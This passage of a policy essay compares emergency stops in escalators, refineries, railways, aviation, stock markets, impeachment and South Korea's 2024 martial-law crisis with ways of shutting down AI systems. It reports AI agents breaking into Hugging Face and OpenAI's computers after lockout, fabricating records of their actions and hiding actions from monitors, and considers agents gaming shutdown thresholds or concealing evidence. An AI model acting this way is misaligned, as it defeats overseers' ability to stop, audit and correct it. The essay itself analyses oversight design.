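Rival governments would also want proof that the other side had stopped. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose adding a processor to each AI chip that could let others verify claims about what the chip has done and will do. They think its most distinctive advantages would be in international governance. The processor faces the same delays as the chip licence, and both sides would have to trust a design that one of them had probably made.

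Stopping the production of new chips is easier to verify. Advanced chips come from a few dozen large, expensive factories, and satellites can show whether a factory is operating. Barnett and colleagues suggest a worldwide moratorium on making them, which they think could delay dangerous AI by decades if it began early enough. Like OpenAI's pause in training in August, a moratorium would mainly affect models that don't exist yet. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on chips that OpenAI was already using, so a moratorium would not have interrupted them.

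## Emergency stops in factories, railways, aviation and financial markets

Licensed chips and international off-switches are still mostly proposals, but people have been stopping dangerous machines for well over a century. Each industry has had to decide who may order a stop. Anyone nearby may stop an escalator, while a government agency may ground a whole type of airliner.

### The escalator button

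An escalator's danger is usually visible, and pressing the red button takes no training or permission. The Nightly's *Escalator accident* quotes a statement in which the MBTA, Boston's transit authority, told the public that "anyone can stop an escalator in an emergency".

The statement followed the death of Steven McCluskey, who fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026. His clothing caught in the escalator and tightened around his throat. About 12 people walked past before somebody called the emergency services roughly 18 minutes later, according to Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe*. Two riders pulled at him briefly and moved on, Perez writes, but nobody pressed the stop button. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later.

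When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, the person ahead did press the button, as WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reported, and the rider escaped with a hand injury. By then the MBTA had run a campaign telling people to use the buttons. One rescue can't show that the campaign worked, but people plausibly act faster if they have thought about the button beforehand. The City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) advises riders to look for the button as they approach an escalator.

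Publicizing an escalator's emergency stop button may encourage people to misuse it, and the abrupt stop can throw riders off their feet. Washington's transit authority once avoided drawing attention to its buttons for fear of pranksters. It put up prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. London instead fines anyone who activates an emergency system without reasonable cause, although it can be impossible to find out afterwards who pressed a button that everyone could reach.

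### Three ways to stop a machine

Factory machines also raise the question of how abruptly to stop. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. The manual for JVL's *MAC050* industrial motor quotes them from the European version of the standard, and Universal Robots' *Glossary* explains what the first two mean for a robot arm.

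| Stop category | Power | Effect on a robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut immediately | Every joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path |
| 1 | Kept on until the machine has stopped, then cut | The arm stays on its path as it comes to rest |
| 2 | Kept on throughout | The arm stops under control and remains powered |

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, depending on a risk assessment of the machine, and must override every other function. Category 2, which leaves the power on, does not qualify, presumably because the machine could move again if its controls are faulty.

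The categories apply fairly well to an AI agent. Cutting the electricity to its server is a category 0 stop and may leave a payment half finished. In a category 1 stop, the operator would complete or cancel the payment before ending the program. Suspending the agent while its program stays loaded and its passwords still work is closer to category 2. That may be good enough for a routine check, but an engineer would not accept a category 2 stop as the emergency stop for a saw.

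### Why a chemical plant needs a sequence

In a refinery or chemical plant, the running process may keep heat, pressure and reactive material under control. If somebody simply cuts the power, a reaction can run away or toxic gas can escape. Operators therefore follow a written sequence of steps to shut the plant down.

Industrial plants have several layers of protection. An alarm first gives the operator a chance to respond. If a measurement then crosses a set threshold, an automatic system of sensors and valves brings the plant to a defined safe state. Relief valves and physical containment come after that. Engineers commonly design the automatic layer so that losing power or a signal also moves the plant towards the safe state.

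These layers can fail. At DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, alarms showed high pressure during a release of methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical. The staff attributed the alarms to a familiar problem with condensed water, and four workers died. OpenAI's on-call staff made a similar mistake in June 2026, when they saw agents using a message board and let the test continue. In 2017, investigators found malware that could reprogram the automatic safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant, but only because it had accidentally shut the plant down.

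US law reserves emergency shutdown for "qualified operators" because a mishandled shutdown can cause an accident. The worker who first notices a danger may have only the right to refuse to work near it. California expanded workers' authority after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery. Any refinery employee in the state may now recommend a shutdown, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one.

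Officials' powers vary too. A federal workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger can't close the plant, because the Secretary of Labor must first persuade a court. Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency can issue its own order when a lawsuit is impractical, but the order lasts for at most sixty days. The rival AI bills in Congress lack a similar arrangement, under which an agency could act first but couldn't keep a system off indefinitely on its own authority.

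### Why one stopped train affects the others

A train that stops unexpectedly is an obstacle to the train behind it. In 1898 the rule book of London's Metropolitan Railway required the guard of a stalled train to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, placing small explosive charges called detonators on the rail. A driver who ran over one had to stop and then proceed cautiously. If no further signal followed, the driver had to treat its absence as a danger signal. A loss of communication therefore stopped the train, as it stops a chip whose licence runs out.

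Trains later became too fast for a guard to walk back far enough to warn them in time. Crews can now clip a wire across the rails, which makes the signalling system register that stretch of track as occupied. The signals behind the train then change to danger without anyone having to make a decision.

Passengers have less control. On current British trains, pulling the alarm at a platform applies the brakes. Between stations it alerts the driver, who can stop there or carry on to the next platform, where people can get out safely. At Holland Park on the London Underground in 2013, a motor fault filled a carriage with smoke and passengers pulled the alarm. It worked, but nobody told them so. They saw no response and couldn't open the doors, so about thirteen climbed out onto the track. In 2023 about 100 people left a train at Clapham Common in much the same way.

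A train can still be dangerous after it stops. In July 2013 an engineer parked an oil train for the night on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec, using both hand brakes and air brakes to hold it. When the lead locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. The air brakes then lost pressure, and the hand brakes were too weak to hold the train alone. It rolled more than seven miles into the town, derailed and caught fire, killing 47 people. Canadian and American regulators responded with rules on how to secure a train after it stops. An AI agent can also leave dangerous work running after its own program has ended, such as tasks it scheduled earlier.

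### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A suspected cause was MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. On 7 November, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) warned that a faulty sensor could cause the software to force the aircraft into a dive, according to Business Jet Traveler. The agency ordered changes to the flight manual but let the 737 MAX keep flying. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 on board.

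China grounded the model the next day. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) followed on 12 March, reasoning that "it cannot be excluded that similar causes may have contributed to both events" (EASA, *Boeing 737-8 MAX and 737-9 MAX*, 2019). The FAA was the last of the world's main aviation regulators to ground it, on 13 March. By then it had information from the wreckage about how the aircraft was configured just after take-off, and better satellite data on its flight path, which together indicated some similarities between the crashes. Boeing also recommended a grounding that day.

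Neither agency waited for proof that the crashes had a common cause. EASA acted because it couldn't rule one out, and the FAA acted because new evidence pointed towards one. EASA's approach seems better after two similar crashes in less than five months, since the lesser measure taken after the first had failed to prevent the second.

The FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), the American order, is about two pages long. It barred US airlines from flying the MAX anywhere, and everyone else from flying it in the United States. Aircraft already in the air could complete their "soonest planned landing" but not take off again. Airlines could get permits for flights without passengers, for instance to reach a repair base. An airline that disobeyed could lose its operating certificate. Anyone with a substantial interest had 60 days to ask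 an appeals court to review the order.

The FAA's order took effect at once, as did the letter that took Anthropic's models offline in June 2026, but unlike the letter, it was public and set out the evidence. The order is evidence that a government can act quickly and still give reasons.

The order did not list what Boeing had to fix. It would last until the FAA decided the emergency no longer required it, which made it about as open-ended as the AI Kill Switch Act. Unlike AI, aviation already had a certification system in which Boeing could propose a repair and the FAA could test it. The FAA ended the grounding on 18 November 2020, twenty months after it began, although US-registered aircraft had to wait until the repair directive was published in the Federal Register.

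Even then, US airlines could not fly the grounded aircraft until they had completed the required corrections, trained their pilots and carried out maintenance, according to the FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020). The agency also reviewed the airlines' training programmes and individually inspected each aircraft built during the grounding. Foreign aircraft needed the same modifications, or equally safe ones, to fly in US airspace. Other countries made their own decisions, and Chinese airlines did not carry passengers on the MAX again until January 2023.

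Grounding every MAX was reasonable because the aircraft shared a design. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010, a US district court was less willing to treat all oil rigs alike. It blocked the Department of the Interior's order for a six-month halt to deepwater drilling, which it called a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters", because the department had assumed that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department replaced the order with another that had the same effect. By the court's logic, a flaw in one AI model justifies stopping all copies of it, but a government would need more evidence to stop other companies' models.

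### Circuit breakers and Knight Capital

US stock markets have a stop that needs no decision-maker. Exchanges introduced circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987, when share prices fell by more than a fifth in a day. The current rule compares the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, with its level at the previous day's close. If the index closed at 7,000 on Monday, the thresholds on Tuesday would be:

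| Fall | Index level | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 7 per cent | 6,510 | Trading pauses for 15 minutes, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later |
| 13 per cent | 6,090 | The same |
| 20 per cent | 5,600 | Trading ends for the day, at whatever time this happens |

The rule fixes in advance what triggers a halt, what it covers and how long it lasts, so officials don't have to defend a judgment during a panic and companies can't lobby for an exception. Trading halts triggered by a 7 per cent fall occurred on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and the markets reopened after 15 minutes each time.

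But a fixed threshold can change the behaviour it is supposed to control. In January 2016, China introduced circuit breakers at 5 and 7 per cent, with the second closing the market for the day. On 7 January, the market crossed both thresholds within half an hour of opening. Investors had good reason to sell before the market closed and they could no longer do so, and their selling pushed prices closer to the threshold. China's securities regulator acknowledged this "magnet effect" and suspended the rule after four trading days.

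A threshold also misses harm that it doesn't measure. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes while the market as a whole barely moved. According to a 2013 order by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US markets, Knight had installed new software on seven of its eight order-handling servers. The eighth still contained an old, unused function, and the new software reused the setting that had once switched it on. When the market opened, that server sent orders over and over because it no longer counted how many had gone through, and Knight made more than four million trades from 212 customer orders.

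Before the opening, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the firm had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. Knight also had no procedure for such an emergency, so its technicians looked for the fault while the system kept trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old function on those servers too.

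Knight's case resembles that of the furniture maker with the looping hinge order, on a much larger scale. Knight had the right to stop its own system and could have disconnected it from the market without first understanding the fault. But it had no automatic limit on its losses and no rule requiring staff to disconnect first and investigate later.

### Who gets to press the button

These cases suggest that the less a stop costs and the easier it is to reverse, the more people are allowed to trigger it. Anyone can stop an escalator, which can start again within minutes. Only a trained operator can order the shutdown of a refinery unit, and only an aviation authority can ground a whole fleet.

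The train alarm is the best evidence that the power to stop a system is more restricted where stopping is more dangerous. A passenger who pulls the handle at a platform, where stopping does little harm, can apply the brakes. Between stations, where stopping might trap people in a smoke-filled tunnel, the same handle only alerts the driver. The refinery is weaker evidence because stopping it is risky and takes expertise, and either could explain why the law restricts who may do it.

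Railway detonators are an exception to the pattern. Drivers, guards and gatekeepers on the Victorian railway all carried them and could stop a train on a busy line. Stopping a train was fairly disruptive, but missing an obstruction could cause a collision, and there was no time to ask a central office. The earlier calculation about OpenAI's alerts accounts for this case because it weighs the harm from a missed danger against the harm from a needless halt, while the pattern is based only on the harm from a needless halt.

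Giving more people authority also doesn't ensure that they use it. Pilots are supposed to abort a landing if their approach is unstable, for example because they are flying too fast or too high. Perez cites Flight Safety Foundation research that found they do so in only about 3 per cent of these cases.

For AI, the pattern supports letting many people pause a single agent but very few withdraw a model from every customer. Pausing a test causes little disruption, so any OpenAI employee who noticed the message board in June should have been able to do it. For people outside the company, the California refinery rule offers a useful compromise. The supplier's night clerk could have a recognised way to recommend a stop to somebody with the power to order it. Given what happened at Holland Park, the clerk should also get an acknowledgement.

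### Where AI differs

A grounded aircraft stays in one place, has a registration, and cannot be copied overnight, and its airline knows where it is. An AI model can run in many places at once, and in July 2026 OpenAI needed nine days to find everywhere its model was running. The FAA could also threaten an airline's certificate, whereas no US statute requires a company to hold a licence to run a model.

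One advantage of software is that a repair can reach every user quickly. In 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars in the United States over their Autosteer feature by sending them an update, and none had to leave the road. Anthropic had a new classifier ready less than three weeks after the government forced it to withdraw its models, while airlines waited twenty months for the MAX to return to service. But quick repairs help only with copies that the developer controls.

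The more fundamental difference is that an AI system may react to the attempt to stop it. Perez writes that a train resists stopping only through momentum, and a chemical reaction only through thermodynamics. In the Saudi plant, humans used malware to attack a safety system, but a capable agent could attack its own. China's circuit breaker is perhaps the closest of the older cases, because traders knew the threshold and acted before the breaker could stop them. An agent that knows what triggers a shutdown could likewise stay just below the threshold or rush to finish before reaching it.

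An AI system could also interfere with the evidence. The FAA relied on wreckage and satellite tracking, which the aircraft could not falsify. Some of OpenAI's agents fabricated records of their actions, so investigators of an AI incident need records that the system could not have written or changed.

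## Impeachment in the United States as a model for AI oversight

An office-holder, like a capable AI agent, can react to an attempt at removal. A president who expects to lose power may hide evidence, pressure investigators or hurry to act while there is still time. Impeachment is the US Constitution's procedure for removing such a president before the next election. Its designers faced a problem that also arises with AI. They had to make it possible to remove a powerful official who resists, without making removal so easy that politicians would misuse it.

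### From the House to the Senate

The procedure runs through both chambers of Congress:

1. A member of the House of Representatives proposes articles of impeachment, which are written charges. A committee usually investigates before the House votes.
2. If a simple majority of the House approves an article, it has impeached the official. This means only that it has brought a charge, as a prosecutor does.
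3. The Senate holds the trial. Members of the House present the case, senators swear to be impartial, and the Chief Justice presides if the accused is the president.
4. The senators vote on each article. Conviction takes two thirds of those present. If all 100 attend, that means 67, so 34 senators can block it.
5. Conviction on any article removes the official. The Senate may then vote, by a simple majority, to bar that person from federal office in future.

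The Senate cannot fine or imprison anyone. Prosecutors can bring a separate case in the ordinary courts, whatever the Senate has decided about the office.

The Constitution allows impeachment for "Treason, Bribery, or other high Crimes and Misdemeanors" but does not define the last phrase. *Indispensable Remedy* (Healy, 2018) argues that the phrase covers much more than crime. James Madison wanted to defend the country against a president's "incapacity, negligence, or perfidy". In 1974 the staff of the House Judiciary Committee sorted the conduct behind past impeachments into abuse of power, personal gain and behaviour grossly incompatible with the office.

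In 1970 Gerald Ford, then House Republican leader, claimed that an impeachable offence was whatever a majority of the House considered it to be (*Presidential Impeachment and Removal*). Healy rejects this because the Constitution sets a legal standard that members of Congress have a duty to apply. In practice Ford was partly right, since the Supreme Court has declined to review how the Senate conducts impeachment trials.

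### Eight convictions since 1789

By the end of 2024, the House had impeached fifteen judges, three presidents (one of them twice), two cabinet secretaries and a senator. The Senate had convicted eight of these 21 people, all judges, most recently in 2010. No president has lost office this way, although Richard Nixon resigned in August 1974, within two weeks of a House committee approving the first article of impeachment against him.

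The last three presidential cases all ended in acquittal:

| President | House impeached | Senate acquitted | Days between | Most votes to convict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill Clinton | 19 December 1998 | 12 February 1999 | 55 | 50 |
| Donald Trump | 18 December 2019 | 5 February 2020 | 49 | 48 |
| Donald Trump | 13 January 2021 | 13 February 2021 | 31 | 57 |

The Clinton case and the first Trump case each lasted more than four months from the opening of the House's inquiry. The 2021 case was quicker because the House held no long inquiry, but Trump's term ended before the trial began, so the only penalty still possible was a ban on holding office again.

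Accused officials keep all their powers until the Senate convicts them. On 3 January 2020, sixteen days after the House first impeached Trump, American forces killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani on Trump's orders. Harry Claiborne, a federal judge in Nevada, went to prison for tax evasion in 1986 and kept drawing his judge's salary until the Senate removed him that October.

Most attempts fail much earlier. On 15 September 2026 the House's Republican majority, helped by some Democrats, blocked another resolution to impeach Trump (Solender, *House quashes another Trump impeachment push with Dem help*, 2026). The same day Thomas Massie, a Republican, introduced articles against Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth (Ferris, *Thomas Massie pushes surprise impeachment vote of Pete Hegseth*, 2026). Massie forced a vote in November, and the House sent eight articles to a committee by 211 votes to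 204. He was the only Republican to oppose the referral (Brittiney V, *Impeachment Dead In This Congress*, 2026).

### A model, an executive or an official

Congress can impeach only the president, the vice president and "civil Officers of the United States". That includes an official with the power to order an AI shutdown, but not an AI model or the executives of the company that runs it. Removing a model or an executive would take a separate procedure based on impeachment.

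The AI Kill Switch Act would give the shutdown power to the Secretary of Homeland Security. The House impeached one Secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, over border policy in February 2024. The vote was 214 to 213, a week after a first attempt had failed, and the Senate dismissed both charges in April without hearing evidence. A future Secretary could face impeachment for shutting down a company's model out of spite, or for refusing to shut down a dangerous one.

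Congress probably couldn't vote a company executive out of a job, because the Constitution forbids bills of attainder, which are laws that punish named people without a trial. A court can bar someone who has committed securities fraud from running a public company. In most other cases the decision belongs to the company's board, which can dismiss a chief executive overnight but may find the dismissal hard to enforce. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and within five days the company agreed to take him back.

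An AI model holds no office and can't swear the oath the Constitution requires of federal officers. Evaluators or officials would have to bring the case against it, its developer would have to defend it, and the penalty would be to withdraw it from use. The dispute would really be between the authorities and the developer, so treating the model as the accused may not add anything. Albania has come closest to testing this, because its government gave an AI system the title of minister.

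### Who could remove Albania's AI minister?

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that Diella, a chatbot on the government's e-Albania website, would become the world's first AI minister. He promised that it would make public tenders "100% incorruptible", according to Shehu (2026) in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*. A week later, Diella appeared on the screens in parliament as a figure in traditional costume and told members, "I may not be human, but I am constitutional", according to the broadcaster DW. Rama gave it the floor during his speech and explained that a presidential decree had made Diella part of his responsibilities, according to Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly*.

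The opposition argued that an algorithm cannot take responsibility for its choices, according to Start Magazine's *Why Diella, the virtual minister of Albania created with AI, ended up*. Thirty-nine opposition members asked the Constitutional Court to strike the passages on Diella from the two decrees appointing the prime minister and the cabinet.

The court rejected the opposition's bid by a majority on 8 October 2026. It held that the use of AI cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers, responsibility or accountability, according to Albanian Daily News' *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment* (2026). Because the decrees had created no new office, the judges found no office-holder whose appointment they could review.

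The court published its full reasons on 9 November. Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) reported that the court described Diella as a tool for processing data in public procurement, with no legal capacity and no rights of its own. The rules on who may become a minister and what other posts a minister may hold therefore don't apply to Diella. Two judges dissented and would have struck out the passages as unconstitutional.

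So nobody can remove Diella from office, because legally it holds none. Several people could take something away from it:

- Rama, who answers for it, could stop using it or drop the title.
- The state agency that built and runs it could switch off the software.
- An administrative court could suspend its face and voice. The actor Anila Bisha asked for this in February 2026, saying that her contract covered only the website's assistant.
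- Parliament could vote Rama out, which would remove the person responsible but leave the program running until a successor decided what to do with it.

The opposition challenged only the chatbot's title, which is separate from the software. Even if the Constitutional Court had struck out the passages, the chatbot could have gone on answering questions on the website.

In November 2025 a special anti-corruption court suspended Belinda Balluku, the deputy prime minister in the same government as Diella. The Constitutional Court of Albania's *Decision no. 08 Date 06.02.2026* (2026) records that the challenge to the suspension rested on a minister's immunity and the separation of powers. The court left the suspension in force, according to Tirana Times' *Deputy Prime Minister Resuspended By Court Ruling* (2026). Unlike Balluku, Diella has no powers to lose and no legal position to defend, and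 a trial of Diella would have examined nobody's conduct unless it looked at Rama's or the agency's.

There are good reasons to examine both the AI and the officials behind it. Lowy Institute's *Albania's AI-generated minister* mentions a worry that political avatars could become convenient scapegoats for unpopular decisions. Ceremonially removing the AI would serve that purpose well. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that prosecutors have also accused senior officials at the agency behind Diella, the AI minister, of rigging tenders, though not the tender for Diella.

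Diella is a mild test because it may have little power to take away. In February, Shehu described it as still a chatbot and quoted an IT expert who saw no public evidence that it had become an autonomous decision-maker. IntelliNews reported in August that the government had not fully explained how it would oversee tenders. The decrees remain in force, and on 31 October Rama presented new Diella services on the website, according to 24 Orë's *Rama prezanton risitë e Diellës në e-Albania* (2026). If a system did award contracts, switching it off would disrupt much more, but under the court's reasoning a human office-holder would still have to answer for it.

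### Six features of impeachment

A model can't hold an office, but a procedure for withdrawing a model from use could still borrow from impeachment. Suppose evaluators find that the model behind the furniture maker's purchasing agent has been hiding some of its actions from its monitors. Thousands of other companies use the same model. The developer has already halted the model, and somebody must decide whether it should ever return to use.

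| Feature | The model | The developer's executives | The official who can order a shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate accuser and judge | Possible: evaluators accuse, a panel decides | Usually missing: the board does both | Yes: the House accuses, the Senate decides |
| Grounds wider than crime | Necessary, because a model can't commit a crime | Yes: poor judgment is enough | Yes |
| Supermajority | Possible, but risky | Rare: most boards decide by simple majority | Yes: two thirds of the Senate |
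| Public record | Useful, if it leaves out methods of attack | Rare | Yes, for the most part |
| Removal without punishment | Yes: withdrawal, with the weights kept | Yes, sometimes with a generous payment | Yes |
| Named successor | Needed, but often missing | The board chooses one | A deputy acts until the Senate confirms a replacement |

The AI Kill Switch Act would be better if it separated the accuser from the judge. Under the bill, the Secretary decides that an incident has occurred, orders the shutdown, and then rules on the company's petition against it. An official who has just taken a model away from thousands of customers will find it hard to admit a mistake a few days later. A panel that had no part in the order could review the evidence afresh.

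Madison's three grounds apply surprisingly well to AI. A triage system that ranks heart-attack patients below patients with sprained ankles shows incapacity. Agents that fabricate records of their actions, as some of OpenAI's did, come close to perfidy, whether or not they meant to deceive anyone. Negligence fits the developer better than the model, because people at OpenAI saw the message board in June and let the test continue.

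A supermajority requirement is harder to justify for an AI model than for an official. Suppose a panel has nine members, each of whom independently reaches the right answer 70 per cent of the time. If five votes are enough to withdraw a model, the panel will fail to withdraw a dangerous model about 10 per cent of the time and will withdraw a safe one equally often. Requiring six votes, or two thirds, reduces wrongful withdrawals to 2.5 per cent but raises failures to withdraw a dangerous model to 27 per cent.

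If half the models that come before the panel are dangerous, a two-thirds rule does less harm overall than a simple majority only when withdrawing a safe model is more than 2.3 times as bad as leaving a dangerous one in use. That is plausible for a president, because a wrongful removal overturns an election and Congress has no ready way to put the president back. It is much less plausible for a model, which its developer can restore within hours if new evidence shows it is safe. A simple majority therefore seems better for withdrawing a model, especially if the panel can hear the case again.

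A public record would have helped in June, because the government never published its evidence against Fable 5. But evidence about a dangerous model may include instructions for using it dangerously. The panel could publish its reasons and withhold the technique until the developer has blocked it, much as security researchers withhold details of a software flaw until it is fixed.

Removal without punishment lets the panel concentrate on future danger. The panel wouldn't have to prove that the developer broke a law, and courts could deal with fines and compensation later. The optional ban on future office is also useful because it prevents a removed official from returning to office. The Senate removed the judge Alcee Hastings in 1989 but didn't impose a ban, and Florida voters elected him to the House of Representatives three years later. Similarly, a developer could make small changes to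 a withdrawn model and release it under another name, unless the panel's decision covered models derived from it.

The vice president takes over as soon as the Senate convicts a president, so the country always has someone who can give orders. Users of an AI model often have no such arrangement. A furniture maker that uses a model to buy hinges, for example, could name an earlier version of the model or an employee as its substitute. The employee may be the safer choice, because the earlier version may have the same fault. Similarly, a vice president may have taken part in the conduct that led to the president's removal.

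### The case for borrowing from impeachment

The best argument for using impeachment as a model is that it makes hasty and partisan removals difficult. No party has held two thirds of the Senate since the 1960s, so a conviction almost always needs votes from the accused's own side. In June 2026, by contrast, a single department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models after a 90-minute ultimatum. If the government had needed a separate panel's approval to keep the models off, Anthropic could have shown the panel its evidence that eight other models produced the same demonstration. The panel might well have let Fable 5 return sooner.

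Such a process would also make a decision easier to accept. A developer that had answered the charges in public, before judges it had not appointed, would have less reason to call a withdrawal political. Its customers could read why they had lost the model, and opponents of a shutdown would know the reasons for it even if they still disagreed.

But a high threshold doesn't make the participants impartial. Alexander Hamilton warned that the strength of the parties might decide an impeachment more than the accused's guilt or innocence. Healy found polls on impeaching Trump in which Democrats and Republicans differed by as much as 65 percentage points. AI companies have political friends and enemies too, and a panel of politicians would probably divide over a model along the same lines.

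Healy recommends a test from the legal scholar Charles Black, who urged members of Congress to ask whether they would give the same answer about a different president. This takes a lot of self-discipline, since everyone knows which president is on trial. AI evaluators could make the comparison by experiment, running the same tests on several companies' models and giving the panel the results without the companies' names. The panel might recognise some models by their style, but it would still have a better chance of judging impartially than the Senate does.

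Congress can also use impeachment, without any new procedure, to check the official who controls the switch. If the Secretary shuts a model down without good reason, a court can review the order. Courts are of little help if the Secretary refuses to stop a dangerous model that belongs to a political ally, because they generally let agencies decide when not to enforce a law. Congress can impeach the Secretary for either the order or the refusal. Elbridge Gerry, a delegate to the Constitutional Convention, said that good officials would not fear impeachments and that a bad one "ought to be kept in fear of them".

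The Senate is unlikely to convict a cabinet secretary. It has never done so, and a secretary who does what the president wants can usually count on the president's party for the 34 votes needed to block a conviction. But an impeachment inquiry can force officials to produce documents and answer questions under oath, which may deter some misuse of the shutdown switch even when everyone expects an acquittal.

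### Where the comparison breaks down

Unlike a president, an AI model may be running on thousands of machines at once, and deleting one copy doesn't affect the others. The comparison still holds because impeachment works by taking away a president's authority to act. The equivalent for a model would be to revoke its passwords, accounts and permissions wherever it has them, so that the remaining copies could produce text but do little else. This would work for a company's purchasing agents and for a government's systems, but not for a copy that a criminal runs with the criminal's own accounts.

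It is also doubtful that Gerry's deterrent would work on software. If a model doesn't plan ahead, the threat of withdrawal by a panel gives it no reason to change its behaviour. A model that does plan ahead might behave better, but it might also learn to hide evidence against it, as an official might. Thornley's first theorem gives a reason to expect such concealment from an agent that prefers to keep running. Developers should therefore not rely on the threat of withdrawal to keep a model in line. The threat could still influence developers themselves, who lose revenue when a model is withdrawn and can spend money on making the next one safer.

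Another difference is that a Senate conviction works because other people stop obeying the president and start obeying the successor. The Senate has no troops to force a president out of the White House. *Impeaching President Donald J. Trump for high crimes and misdemeanors* (Green, 2026), a resolution that the House sent to committee in December, quotes Hegseth describing the normal chain of command. When defending military operations in November 2026, he said they were "ordered by the commander in chief, then ordered by myself" and carried out by American troops. After a conviction, everyone in that chain would have to refuse the former president's orders. A removal can fail if the people below don't go along with it, as OpenAI's dismissal of Altman did.

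An AI agent doesn't depend on loyal subordinates in this way. The program that executes its requests doesn't check whether the model still has the right to make them. This can make removal easier as long as the agent needs an outside system such as a bank's, because the bank can set its system to refuse every request from the furniture maker's agent. This argument is weaker for agents that have gained control of the machines they depend on, as OpenAI's did in July.

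The same difference could eventually weaken the impeachment of humans. If AI agents carried out a president's orders in place of officials and soldiers, a convicted president who still controlled the agents might be able to ignore the Senate's verdict. Designers could require government agents to check who legally holds an office before accepting its orders, and could keep the list of office-holders where no single official can change it. That would preserve something like human subordinates' refusal to obey a removed president, provided the president's own staff didn't control the check.

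The most obvious problem is that impeachment is too slow for an emergency. The fastest of the three recent presidential cases took 31 days from charge to verdict, more than fifty times as long as the July agents took to spread through several of Hugging Face's clusters. Congress can act quickly, and in January 2021 the House impeached Trump one week after the attack on the Capitol. But no trial, even one before a small expert panel, would stop an agent within minutes. Impeachment can be a model only for deciding whether to restart a system that somebody else has already stopped.

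That defence fails if the system keeps running until the verdict, as a president keeps governing. An accused model could keep doing harm, and it might alter the records that the panel needs. Leaving a president in power during the trial makes sense because voters chose the president and the House can bring charges by a majority of one. Nobody elected the model, and its users can often manage without it for a few weeks. The case for suspending a model before the verdict is therefore stronger than for any president, and some constitutions suspend even presidents as soon as parliament has impeached them.

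## Faster ways to take power away: South Korea, the 25th Amendment and votes of no confidence

South Korea's constitution lets parliament suspend a president's powers before a court decides whether to remove him. After President Yoon Suk Yeol imposed martial law in December 2024, parliament cancelled the order and then suspended his powers, and a court later removed him from office. Because these steps were separate, the country could act within hours and still give him a full hearing.

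### Six hours of martial law

Yoon declared martial law on television at 10:29 p.m. on 3 December. He accused the opposition, which controlled the National Assembly, of paralysing the government. The military suspended political activity and took control of the media, and hundreds of soldiers surrounded the Assembly.

The constitution requires martial law to end when a majority in parliament demands it, as Fortune (2024) noted, so the soldiers' task was to prevent a vote. The commander of the army's special forces later told lawmakers that Yoon had phoned with orders to break down the door and "drag out the lawmakers who are inside", according to ABC News' *A look at the events that led up to the detention*. The commander did not carry out the orders. Lawmakers climbed walls and fences to get in, and at about 1 a.m. all 190 who had reached the chamber, including 18 from Yoon's party, voted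 to end martial law. The troops soon began to withdraw, and the government formally lifted martial law at 4:30 a.m.

The vote cancelled one order but left Yoon in command of the armed forces. The leader of his party warned that he might try again. Even so, on 7 December most of the party boycotted a vote to impeach him, and only 195 of the Assembly's 300 members took part, five short of the number needed. A week later the Assembly impeached him by 204 votes to 85. His powers were suspended when he received a copy of the resolution, as The Asia Business Daily's *When Does President Yoon's Authority Suspension Begin If Impeachment Is Passed?* explains. The prime minister, Han Duck-soo, became acting president.

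The Constitutional Court had the final decision. It held eleven hearings and examined 16 witnesses, according to Hong in *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*. Yoon argued that martial law had been too brief to do any harm. The court rejected this argument, and on 4 April 2025 all eight sitting judges voted to remove him.

| Step | Votes needed | Result | Time since the declaration | Equivalent for an AI model |
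|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping the act | A majority of the Assembly | 190 to 0 | About two and a half hours | Blocking one kind of request or action |
| Interim suspension | Two thirds of the Assembly | 204 to 85 | 11 days | Halting the model and revoking its access |
| Final judgment | Six judges | 8 to 0 | 122 days | Deciding whether it may return to use |

A criminal court decided Yoon's punishment separately. In February 2026 it sentenced him to life in prison for insurrection, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026), and his appeal is still under way.

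### Suspend first, judge later

The ten days before the suspension were dangerous because Yoon could have declared martial law again after parliament stopped it. OpenAI's agents had a similar opportunity in July 2026, and broke into OpenAI's own computers after Hugging Face had locked them out. A rule that suspends any system caught breaking into someone else's servers might have prevented this, but only if somebody had known whose agents they were.

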